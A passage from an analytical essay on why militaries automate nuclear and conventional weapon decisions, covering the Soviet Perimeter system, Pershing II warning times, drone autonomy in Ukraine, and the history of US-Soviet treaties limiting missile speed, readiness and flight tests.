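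A more general fear of surprise attack could have led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. American submarines could already fire at Soviet territory from much closer than the silos in the United States. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, says he firmly believed from the mid-1970s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. Leonid Brezhnev's personal dread of ordering a launch may also have contributed. He "trembled" when officers asked him to press a launch button in a 1972 exercise, according to a general quoted in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, argues that Perimeter appealed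 to Brezhnev partly because it relieved him of responsibility for the launch decision.

Pershing II probably added urgency to the later stages. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

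#### Could Pershing II reach Moscow?

Kataev also said that the missiles' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missile silos. Yet CSIS's *Pershing 2* gives a range of 1,700 kilometres, and Moscow is about 2,000 kilometres from the bases in south-western Germany. The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) put the nominal range at 1,800 kilometres but added that the Soviets knew the contractor had originally claimed 2,500. That would have been enough to hit Moscow and some sites as far as the Urals. The launchers were also mobile, and Lübeck, near the East German border, is only a little over 1,700 kilometres from Moscow. A cautious Soviet planner therefore could not rule out an attack on the capital.

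Accounts of the warning time also differ. Beudot repeats a claim that the Pershing II could destroy Moscow in six minutes. The CIA estimated that radars on the Soviet border would first detect the missile eight to ten minutes before impact, which it called "essentially" useless as nuclear warning. According to Korobushin, Soviet radars would confirm the course of missiles launched from the United States about 14 minutes before the first impact. Sending a launch order took 13 seconds and readying the Soviet missiles took 60, which left almost 13 minutes for everything else. He thought this was enough even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. Against the Pershing II, the same steps would leave about seven to nine minutes, which helps explain the CIA's judgment.

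The Soviets had therefore made launch orders faster to carry out before they gave up any time for judgement. Perimeter also reduced the pressure to launch quickly, because it was designed to retaliate even after Moscow was destroyed. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter stayed in service after a treaty eliminated the Pershing II missile, which also suggests that countering the missile was not its only purpose.

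#### Did a person still decide?

Soviet witnesses disagree about how automatic the system was. Korobushin said that it would launch every remaining missile without anyone pressing a button, although it was normally switched off. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed a fully automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Blair describes a partly automatic system, in which a small team at the radio station performed certain mechanical steps. Beudot, drawing on David Hoffman's history of the system, describes three officers in a bunker who would make the final decision. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's designers, hoped that the officers might refuse to launch, but Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would obey.

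If Surikov is right, the timing of the rejection counts against a simple link between speed and automation. Hines and colleagues infer that it came after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, when Pershing II was already in Germany. The Soviet command would then have rejected the fully automatic trigger just when its leaders had the least warning. The delegation rule implies the same choice when a wrong launch is catastrophic. General Andrian Danilevich, another Soviet planner, gave a similar reason, saying that his colleagues considered automatic triggers too dangerous. He added that better warning systems and readier missiles had made them unnecessary.

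The United States answered the same fear by giving more people the power to launch. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on US soil. This practice, called pre-delegation, leaves the decision to a human, but one who may know little about the wider situation. Fast weapons can therefore lead a president to delegate a decision to commanders rather than automate it.

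Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes that automation depends mainly on how confident a country is that its forces could retaliate after an attack. The less confident it is, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with automation. Surikov's testimony fits this explanation, since he said knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their communications, launchers or missiles to survive an attack and respond. Shorter warning times reduce a country's confidence that it could retaliate, but so do unreliable equipment and vulnerable bases. Unlike a theory based on speed alone, Horowitz's explanation predicts that two countries facing equally fast missiles will automate to different degrees.

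In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin revived the argument for automating US nuclear retaliation. They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" because they thought faster attacks might leave American leaders too little time to respond. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare 2020) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured other military uses of AI, rejected the idea. Horowitz expects most militaries to share this reluctance because they want weapons that work and their leaders do not want to limit their own choices. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

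### Jamming, manpower and data

Many militaries automate for reasons unrelated to fast weapons, and the clearest evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Pilots there steer small attack drones through an onboard camera, often at around 100 kilometres an hour. Jammers cut the radio link, commonly in the last few hundred metres of the flight, so drone makers added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the rest of the way. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attack that had needed eight or nine drones might then need only one or two, which would also save money.

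But jamming does not always lead to autonomy. By 2025 both armies were also flying drones that trail kilometres of optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot interrupt. The pilot keeps control until impact, though the drone has a shorter range and its cable can snag. A rule that protected human control could encourage such links, whereas a limit on missile speed would not affect these drones.

Shortages of soldiers create another incentive to automate. A drone that needs a pilot's full attention occupies one trained person, who might be able to supervise several drones if they were more autonomous. But a robot can take a soldier's place at the front while a person still makes the decisions. In Ukraine, for example, many of the ground vehicles that carry supplies and wounded soldiers run by remote control.

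In 2025 Russia began using jet-powered versions of its long-range attack drones, which are harder for a pilot to catch with a small interceptor drone than the older propeller-driven ones. The added speed gives the defender a reason to automate the final chase. Slower weapons might therefore discourage this kind of autonomy, but they would not discourage the other kind seen in the war.

Data can overwhelm people even when no weapon is approaching. Klare treats this overload as a motive for automating that is separate from lack of time, because satellites, radars and aircraft now supply more data than commanders can read. An analyst who needs five minutes for each image can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. If 960 arrive in that time, headquarters must hire nine more analysts, ignore most of the images or let software sort them. AI targeting software can do this sorting, and its speed can then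 determine how fast its users work.

Designers may also automate because they trust the machine more than the operator. Ryabikhin writes that Soviet engineers first planned to let operators of the early-warning satellites assess a visual picture alongside the automatic channel. They later removed the operators' channel, arguing that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. Operators could still argue that a warning was false, but the system raised the threat level automatically. In terms of the delegation rule, the designers believed that people had the higher error rate even when they had enough time.

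Endurance is another motive for automation. Horowitz observes that uncrewed bombers and submarines could stay on patrol for months or years, which might appeal to a country with few nuclear weapons. An uncrewed submarine that waits for months is not a fast weapon, but putting a nuclear weapon on it could still remove a person from an important decision.

### When automation is the source of speed

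Speed and automation can also reinforce each other. Suppose two hostile navies start with people in charge and 60 seconds for each decision. The first automates because it is short of sailors, and its ships begin to react almost instantly. The second navy's officers now have only 5 seconds. By the figures in the table, with a wrong shot counted as a loss of 100, their expected loss rises from 3 to 31, so the second navy automates too. If the first navy later recruits enough sailors, it cannot safely put them back in charge, because its opponent has also become faster.

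The first navy became faster by automating, while the second automated in response to speed. A researcher who studied only one of them would find support for only one account, either Altmann and Sauer's or Klare's. The order of events can show what started the process, as it does for Perimeter, but not what keeps it going.

The loop could spread from conventional forces to nuclear ones. Horowitz suggests that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war at machine speed may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, because they fear having no time to deliberate later. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that automation can speed up defeat as well as victory. Klare points to a technical link between conventional and nuclear forces. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Pentagon's new command network for conventional forces and its nuclear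 command system "intertwined", so data from a fast conventional battle could raise the apparent nuclear threat. Horowitz also gives a reason for doubt, since nuclear planners have always had to consider sudden conventional defeat.

A more basic objection is that faster decisions do not speed up the rest of war. Armies still need time to move fuel and ammunition, and missiles still take time to reach their targets. If a headquarters takes three minutes to find a target and two to approve the strike, and the missile then flies for fifteen, removing human approval saves only 10 per cent of the total time. Horowitz makes a similar point about mobile missile launchers, which may move before a weapon arrives even if AI finds them.

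This objection is convincing for long campaigns and distant targets, where a military gives up little by keeping a person in charge. It is weaker where weapons act at close range or through a network. If software can detect and shoot at a nearby drone in one second, adding a person who needs five seconds to decide makes the response take six times as long. Cyber operations have no flight time to make such a delay less significant, and proposed space-based interceptors would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines burn. Slow logistics also wouldn't stop two automated forces from exchanging fire within seconds and drawing their governments into a war that lasts for years.

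## Which treaties have limited speed or warning time?

If fast weapons push militaries to automate, treaties that restricted such weapons should show whether governments can reduce that pressure. Between 1972 and 1997, Washington and Moscow negotiated five agreements with clauses relevant to speed, readiness or warning time, but none set a minimum time for a decision.

| Agreement | What the relevant clause restricted | What became of the agreement |
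|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rapid reloading of missile-defence launchers | In force until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Rapid reloading of long-range missile launchers; missiles that fly part of an orbit | Never entered into force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | In force from 1988 to 2019 |
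| START II, 1993 | Multiple warheads on land-based long-range missiles | Never entered into force |
| ABM demarcation texts, 1997 | The speed of missile-defence interceptors and of their test targets | Never entered into force |

### Launchers, radars and orbits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, because a defence can give the other side a reason to hurry. Suppose a country has 3,000 warheads and expects a surprise attack to leave it with 300. If the attacker has 100 interceptors, at least 200 of those will get through, so the country can wait and still retaliate. If the attacker has 1,000, perhaps none will, and the country's leaders may feel they have to fire before the attack lands.

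The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two sites with 100 launchers each, and a protocol cut this to one site in 1974. Article V(2) also prohibited "automatic or semi-automatic or other similar systems for rapid reload" of the launchers. "Automatic" here refers to the loading machinery, not the decision to fire. The clause kept the launcher limit meaningful, because each country could count launchers by satellite but not interceptors in a storage shed, and a launcher that could fire three times in quick succession would have been equivalent to three launchers.

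Article VI allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar there gives leaders time by detecting an approaching attack, but it is exposed and poorly placed to guide interceptors across the whole country. A radar deep inland could help with both warning and guidance. In 1983 the United States revealed that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border, according to NTI. Two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolai Detinov, later wrote that the radar was meant to close a gap in warning coverage, and that a legal site further north would have cost much more. If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty partly to get more warning. In 1989 it agreed to remove the radar, which had never gone into operation.

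SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) applied the same reasoning to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It also counted launchers, so Article IV(5)(c) banned "systems for rapid reload of ICBM launchers", and neighbouring clauses banned storing surplus missiles near launchers. Some Soviet silos could be reloaded because they ejected the missile with compressed gas before its engine lit. A reload ban limits how soon a country could fire a second salvo, but it doesn't give anyone more time to assess the first one.

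Article IX came closer to protecting warning time. It banned "fractional orbital missiles", which enter a low orbit and brake before completing a circuit. Such a missile could shorten the warning by reaching the United States from the south, because most American warning radars faced north. The flight itself took longer. If the direct route is 10,000 kilometres, the southern one is about 30,000, which takes more than an hour at orbital speed. From the early 1970s, satellites could detect the launch itself, so the missile lost much of its advantage and became easier to give up. The Soviet Union had 18 launchers for these missiles and retired them by 1983, although the treaty never entered into force.

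SALT II also required each side to announce planned ICBM launches in advance. Officers who expect a test launch can dismiss the resulting alarm sooner. But the rule exempted single test launches that stayed within a country's own territory, as many Soviet ones did. A separate 1988 agreement extended notification to all launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles.

President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States and the Soviet Union each said they would comply as long as the other did. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, President Reagan ended this arrangement in May 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations, though the Soviets apparently kept to the limits through 1987.

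### Multiple warheads and interceptor speeds

START II would have limited land-based ICBMs to one warhead each, which would have reduced the pressure to fire quickly without making any missile slower. Suppose two countries have 100 silo missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. With one warhead per missile, it would need 200 missiles, twice as many as it has. The limit therefore removes much of the gain from striking first, and so much of the other country's reason to launch on warning.

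The US Senate approved START II in 1996. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000, but on the condition that the treaty would take effect only if the United States also approved the 1997 ABM texts, which it never did. Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States still finished reducing its silo missiles to one warhead each in 2014, a unilateral step of the kind Schelling recommended, but Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own.

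Of the five agreements, only the 1997 texts used speed itself as a legal test. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles but not defences against shorter-range ones, known as theatre missile defences, and it did not define the boundary between the two. NTI traces four years of negotiations over that boundary. In 1993 the United States proposed defining a theatre defence as one whose targets travel no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no further than 3,500 kilometres. The two limits are linked because a ballistic missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres a second to fly 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to fly 10,000.

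Russia wanted to limit the interceptor as well, to 3 kilometres a second. The United States refused because this would have ruled out faster interceptors that its navy and air force were planning. In July 1994 it instead suggested limits of 3 kilometres a second for land-based interceptors, 4.5 for sea-based ones and 5.5 for air-based ones. The final texts cleared interceptors of up to 3 kilometres a second, provided nobody tested them against targets beyond the agreed speed and range. For faster interceptors, the texts limited only the speed and range of the test targets. The parties also declared that they had no plans for land- or air-based interceptors above 5.5 kilometres a second or sea-based ones above 4.5.

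The parties chose these numbers to fit the weapons each side already wanted to build. Checking compliance required more information than satellites could supply, so the parties agreed to give ten days' notice of interceptor tests and to exchange details of their programmes every year. The Clinton administration never sent the texts to the Senate, and they never entered into force. Their purpose was to keep defences too weak to stop a nuclear retaliation. Slower interceptors give the defender's officers less time to decide, because the interceptors have to be launched earlier to reach the same point.

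### How the INF Treaty banned a whole class

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It covered all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

The dispute began with the SS-20, which the Soviet Union deployed in the late 1970s. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) points out that Soviet missiles had threatened Western Europe for decades, but crews had to fuel the older ones shortly before launch, and many sat in fixed silos. The SS-20 used solid fuel, moved by road and carried up to three warheads. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Only 108 were fast Pershing IIs. The other 464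 were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and take more than two hours to cover 2,000 kilometres.

The treaty therefore eliminated slow weapons as well as fast ones. A retrospective in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls both destabilising, the ballistic missiles because they arrived quickly and the cruise missiles because they flew below radar coverage.

Negotiators had considered a deal that would have kept the fast Pershing II missile out of Europe. In July 1982, during a walk in the Swiss mountains, Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise in which each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, but the American ones would hold only cruise missiles. Both governments rejected it. Officials in Washington objected that the United States would give up its fast ballistic missiles while the Soviet Union kept its own, which made the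 limit on speed look unfair.

Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. A US official interviewed for ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) remembers that people saw this "zero option" as an attempt to sabotage the talks, since the United States had nothing deployed to trade for well over a thousand Soviet warheads. It became acceptable after the American missiles arrived and Gorbachev came to power. The need for equal limits also favored zero. Another participant recalls in WGBH's *Soviet-American Arms Control Negotiations* that the United States had some missiles of one group in storage but none deployed. Any equal number above zero would have meant deploying them, so the Soviets suggested zero.

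A complete ban is also easier to check than a partial one. Under a complete ban, any missile an inspector finds is a violation, whereas under a limit of 100, an inspector who finds 60 at one base still has to establish how many exist elsewhere. A complete ban also requires the army to stop training with the weapon, so a hidden stock becomes less useful every year.

A limit on flight time would have been much harder to enforce, because flight time depends on where the launcher is parked. A missile with a range of 1,800 kilometres might reach Moscow from the eastern edge of West Germany but not from Spain, and its crew could drive it between them. Range was a cruder measure, but each side could estimate it from the missile's size and test flights.

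The INF Treaty's inspections were more intrusive than those of any earlier nuclear treaty. The two governments exchanged data and photographs, and inspectors visited INF bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016) describes the continuous monitoring of the factory at Votkinsk that had made the SS-20. The factory still produced a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage, so inspectors at the gate had to check that no SS-20s left among them. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a plant in Utah. Inspections ran for 13 years because experts expected the missiles to be obsolete by about then. After that, any hidden missiles would be of little use, and a government that wanted to break out of the treaty would have to build new ones.

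### What the parties gained

George Shultz, who negotiated the treaty as US secretary of state, later explained its benefit in terms of time. He told Maynes (2019), in *Demise of US-Russian Nuclear Treaty Triggers Warnings*, that such missiles hit "only about 10 or 11 minutes" after launch, which leaves little time to respond. Gorbachev also remembered the short flight time as a danger, telling Lifflander (2012) that the Pershing II was "like holding a gun to our head" and made a war by accident or technical fault more likely.

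By the CIA's and Korobushin's estimates, removing the Pershing II lengthened the shortest warning of an attack by land-based missiles by only perhaps four to six minutes, to about 14. It did not lengthen the warning of an attack by submarine-launched missiles, which the treaty did not limit. When the Pershing II arrived, US commanders in Europe already had 400 submarine-launched Poseidon missiles set aside for a European war, according to Anderson and Nelson, as well as thousands of air-delivered and short-range weapons.

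There is no good evidence that either country relaxed its alert or removed any automation because the missiles were gone. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter. In September 1991, four months after the United States destroyed the last of its INF missiles, President George H. W. Bush took bombers and some silo missiles off alert, and Gorbachev responded with similar steps. The hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow that August and the Soviet Union's ongoing collapse explain these decisions better than the missiles' removal does, though the timing is consistent with the idea that longer warning times let countries relax their alert. Both countries also kept many long-range missiles ready to launch within minutes.

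The parties had other reasons for wanting the treaty. West European leaders feared that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend theirs, and they asked for American missiles mainly as proof of commitment. A Pentagon official involved in the discussions told Anderson and Nelson that nobody had mentioned a target for the missiles more specific than Soviet territory. Large protests against the missiles then gave the same leaders a reason to want them removed. The Soviet Union feared a sudden strike on its leadership, but it may also have preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Shortening Soviet decision time was at most a secondary aim for NATO, which gave up that advantage without much regret.

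### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty ended because the United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect after the required six months. His administration wanted to stop small attacks from other countries and planned to put interceptors in Alaska and at sea. According to NTI, Pentagon reviewers had already found that some planned tests could break the treaty, including one using ship-based radars to track long-range targets. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. But in 2018 he presented a hypersonic glider and other new weapons as Russia's answer to it. If he meant it, ending a limit on defences helped to produce the manoeuvrable weapons that now worry advocates of restricting speed.

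The INF Treaty failed because one party cheated and both had come to resent a rule that did not bind anyone else. Analyses cited by Anderson and Nelson found that only eight countries besides the superpowers could build missiles with ranges above 300 kilometres in the late 1980s. Twenty years later, several of Russia's neighbours had such missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, the Russian defence minister raised the idea of withdrawal with his American counterpart in 2005, and in 2007 Russia tried to persuade other states to accept the ban. When that failed, Russia secretly developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729.

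Inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the missile. Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for sea-based weapons, and then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. It also wanted to leave because China had never joined. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, argued that the treaty constrained "exactly one country", the United States.

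The 9M729 is a cruise missile and probably flies slower than sound, but the treaty covered it because of its range. The ban on short-flight ballistic missiles therefore collapsed over a slow weapon. Covering the whole class of missiles made the rule fair and easy to inspect, but it also meant that a violation involving one type put the limits on all the others at risk. Anderson and Nelson blame the treaty's rigidity for much of its decline and recommend that future agreements include better ways to review terms and settle disputes.

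New START, signed in 2010, capped the deployed long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It did not limit speed, but its caps covered Avangard, a Russian glider that rides on an ICBM. The parties could extend the treaty only once and did so in 2021. They paused inspections during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that this left the two countries without any limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades, and mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

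Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a year if Washington did the same, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that in July, Russia's envoy in Geneva accused the United States of being ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Doing so is a form of breakout from a warhead limit. Because the missiles and warheads already exist, a country can start to exceed the limit much sooner than if it had to build new missiles.

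By late September the Kremlin was complaining that arms-control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's participation is still notable because its absence helped to end the INF Treaty and to block a successor to New START.

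### Intermediate-range missiles in late 2026

Russia has brought back the kind of missile that the INF Treaty was written to eliminate. It first fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024. In December 2025 President Zelensky said that Russia had nearly finished moving the system to Belarus, and American researchers identified a possible base near Krichev, in the country's east. By June 2026 the missile was in Belarus and could reach all of Europe within minutes, according to ifeng's *惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. A ballistic missile would cover the roughly 1,200 kilometres from Krichev to Berlin in about nine minutes, giving Berlin about as little warning as Moscow had of the Pershing II.

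NATO has no equivalent missile in Germany. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would temporarily station Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks and the faster SM-6, in the country. The joint statement with Berlin also mentioned hypersonic weapons still in development. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration had effectively shelved the plan. According to ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026), Pentagon officials worried about provoking Russia. The war with Iran had also used up large numbers of Tomahawks.

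Chancellor Friedrich Merz then said on 9 July that he had agreed to buy Tomahawks for Germany itself and would station them on German soil. Government sources told Reuters that Washington had promised to approve the sale, including Typhon launchers, in August (*Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, 2026). The size of the order is secret. Six European countries are also developing their own long-range missiles, but a German official would not say whether any would be ready before 2030. The Tomahawk is slow, so the purchase would not again put Moscow within ten minutes of a missile strike, although radar may detect the missile late.

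China has the largest missile force in Asia, and no treaty has ever limited it. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 1,300 ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and 500 with ranges of 3,000 to 5,500. Some of them carry hypersonic gliders. The US Army took its Typhon missile system to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there, and American marines trained with it in Japan in September 2025. A new INF Treaty would therefore require China to give up far more missiles than the United States has in the region. The zero option required something similar of the Soviet Union, which accepted only after American missiles had arrived in Europe.

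### What the lasting limits had in common

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about three decades, and both limited large objects that take years to develop or build. A slow dispute procedure is good enough if breakout takes even longer. The United States spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, for example, and after six years of argument it was still not operational. The INF Treaty also had inspectors at the bases and factories for as long as the old missiles remained useful, and the known violation came after the inspectors had left.

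Both treaties also took away little that the parties needed. The United States closed its only ABM site in 1976, four years after signing, and NATO could still threaten Soviet territory from submarines and aircraft. This made agreement easier, but it also kept the gain in decision time small, because those submarines and aircraft could also attack on short notice. Governments would find it much harder to accept limits on them too.

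The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on such limits between themselves because they owned most of the relevant weapons. This was no longer true by 2007, when Russia looked for other countries to join the INF Treaty and found none. It is even less true of the missiles now in Asia.

Only the 1997 texts address speed directly, and they did so to protect nuclear retaliation rather than decision time. The reload clauses protected launcher counts, and START II reduced the benefit of striking first. The bans on fractional orbital missiles and INF-class missiles did remove weapons that shortened warning time, but the first applied to a type of missile and the second to a range in kilometres. Governments have thus agreed to limits that give leaders more time, though usually for several other reasons, and have found it easier to ban a recognisable kind of weapon than to regulate its speed.

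## Could fast missiles be restricted by limiting flight tests?

Governments can restrict a missile before anyone deploys it by agreeing not to test it. An army can hide finished missiles, but it cannot learn whether they work on a new flight path without flying them. Other countries will notice these flights, because satellites detect the rocket's heat and radars track the warhead on its way down. The limits on test-target speed in the 1997 texts on missile defence relied on such detection. There may be no equivalent restriction for software, because engineers can test it indoors.

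A few secret tests would leave a military with serious doubts about a missile's reliability. If a missile succeeds in all of its n tests, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The missile could therefore still fail up to 63 per cent of the time after three successes, and up to 14 per cent after 20.

These doubts weaken a surprise attack more than they weaken retaliation. In January 1992, US strategic bombers used 13 bases. If an attacker sent one missile to each, and each missile had an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of all 13 working would be only about 5 per cent. A country retaliating with the same 13 missiles could expect about ten to arrive, which is probably enough to deter an attack. Sending two missiles to each base would raise the attacker's chance to 59 per cent, but only if the failures were independent. A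 design flaw undetected in testing could make every missile fail in the same way.

Robert Sherman, a congressional aide, wanted to ban all flight tests of ballistic missiles for this reason. In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1991), he wrote that a country needs five things to disarm its opponent: accuracy, surprise, enough warheads for each silo, a way to find submarines, and reliability. A complete ban would weaken accuracy, surprise and reliability, and its effect would grow as the missiles aged. He thought an annual quota of tests would achieve little. Space launches, which use similar rockets, would offer the main opportunity for cheating. Sherman proposed prohibiting high-speed re-entry and any space rocket that closely resembled a missile, but he expected secret tests of guidance systems aboard spacecraft to be harder to prevent.

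### Submarine missiles on low trajectories

A narrower ban could target only the fastest flight paths. A missile fired over less than its full range has fuel to spare, and its crew can use that fuel to send it on a lower, faster path called a depressed trajectory. The difference is like that between lobbing a ball and throwing it hard and flat. If the Earth were flat and airless and the missile reached full speed at once, three formulas would describe its flight:

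range = v² · sin(2θ) / g

peak height = v² · sin²(θ) / 2g

flight time = 2v · sin(θ) / g

Here v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. The lowest speed that covers 1,850 kilometres is 4.3 kilometres a second, at an angle of 45 degrees. The missile climbs to about 460 kilometres and lands after 10.2 minutes. A missile launched at 6 kilometres a second can cover the same distance at an angle of 15 degrees, climbing to only 125 kilometres and landing after 5.3 minutes.

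In *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated such flights with a computer model of the Trident II, the most advanced American submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The model included engine burn time, the atmosphere and the curve of the Earth.

| Flight | Peak height | Flight time | Typical error along the flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 km, standard path | 1,340 km | 29.2 minutes | 0.13 km |
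| 1,850 km, standard path | 450 km | 12.5 minutes | Not given |
| 1,850 km, low path | 120 km | 7.2 minutes | 1.3 to 2.4 km |
| 3,000 km, low path | 155 km | 10.1 minutes | 1.1 to 2.0 km |
| 3,000 km, low path, hypothetical faster missile | 370 km | 7.7 minutes | 2.7 to 7.7 km |

Existing missiles could probably fly these flattened paths with little modification. Flying flat from launch would put dangerous stress on a missile in the thick lower air, but it could avoid this by climbing normally to about 100 kilometres and then turning sharply. Some warheads might need a thicker heat shield. Flattening the path further would save almost no time, because air resistance would slow the missile.

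The low path is less accurate because the warhead enters the atmosphere at a shallow angle and spends longer in air whose winds and density nobody can predict exactly. Gronlund and Wright found that the resulting error along the flight path is roughly proportional to 1/sin³ of the entry angle. On the standard 7,400-kilometre flight, the warhead enters at about 30 degrees and the atmosphere adds an error of 70 metres. On the 1,850-kilometre low path, it enters at 9 degrees, so by the same rule the error would be 70 × (sin 30° / sin 9°)³, or about 2,300 metres.

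An error of two kilometres would spoil an attack on a missile silo but not on an airfield, since a large nuclear warhead can disable aircraft several kilometres away. Bombers on alert needed seven to ten minutes after a submarine launch to escape, so a missile on a low path could hit many of them on the ground. To threaten silos and bunkers, an attacker would also need a manoeuvring warhead that could steer into a steeper descent.

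Low paths could affect decision time more than they affect the bombers. At 1,850 kilometres, the low path saves about five minutes, more than the roughly three minutes that Barrett and colleagues allowed a president to decide in an attack from near the coast. Gronlund and Wright worried most that a country facing such missiles would adopt launch on warning or shorten its procedures for making decisions in a crisis. But the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarine missiles would fly standard paths, and in 1991 neither superpower appeared interested in developing missiles to fly low ones.

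### A minimum height for test flights

Gronlund and Wright proposed banning any test that peaked below three-quarters of the height of the most efficient path over the same distance. For a 1,850-kilometre flight, the minimum peak would be about 340 kilometres, nearly three times the height of the fast path. A missile peaking at that height would still take about 11 minutes to arrive. Other countries could check compliance from the flight's range and peak height, without inspecting the missile. Permitted flights would also end in a fairly steep descent, so engineers would learn little from them about the shallow descent of a fast flight.

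They wanted two further bans to prevent improvements. One covered faster boosters, the rockets that accelerate the warheads. A new booster that reached about 10 kilometres a second could cover 3,000 kilometres in roughly seven minutes and threaten every bomber base, but its designers might need 20 to 30 test flights over many months. The other ban covered manoeuvring warheads, because missiles on the low path would remain too inaccurate to attack silos without them.

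The main weakness of the height rule is that a country could leave the agreement and quickly finish the necessary tests, because existing missiles can almost certainly fly low already. Gronlund and Wright replied that these missiles would still be too slow to catch the bombers based furthest inland. A country could also disguise a low flight as a failed ordinary test, but repeated failures in which nobody destroyed the straying missile would look suspicious.

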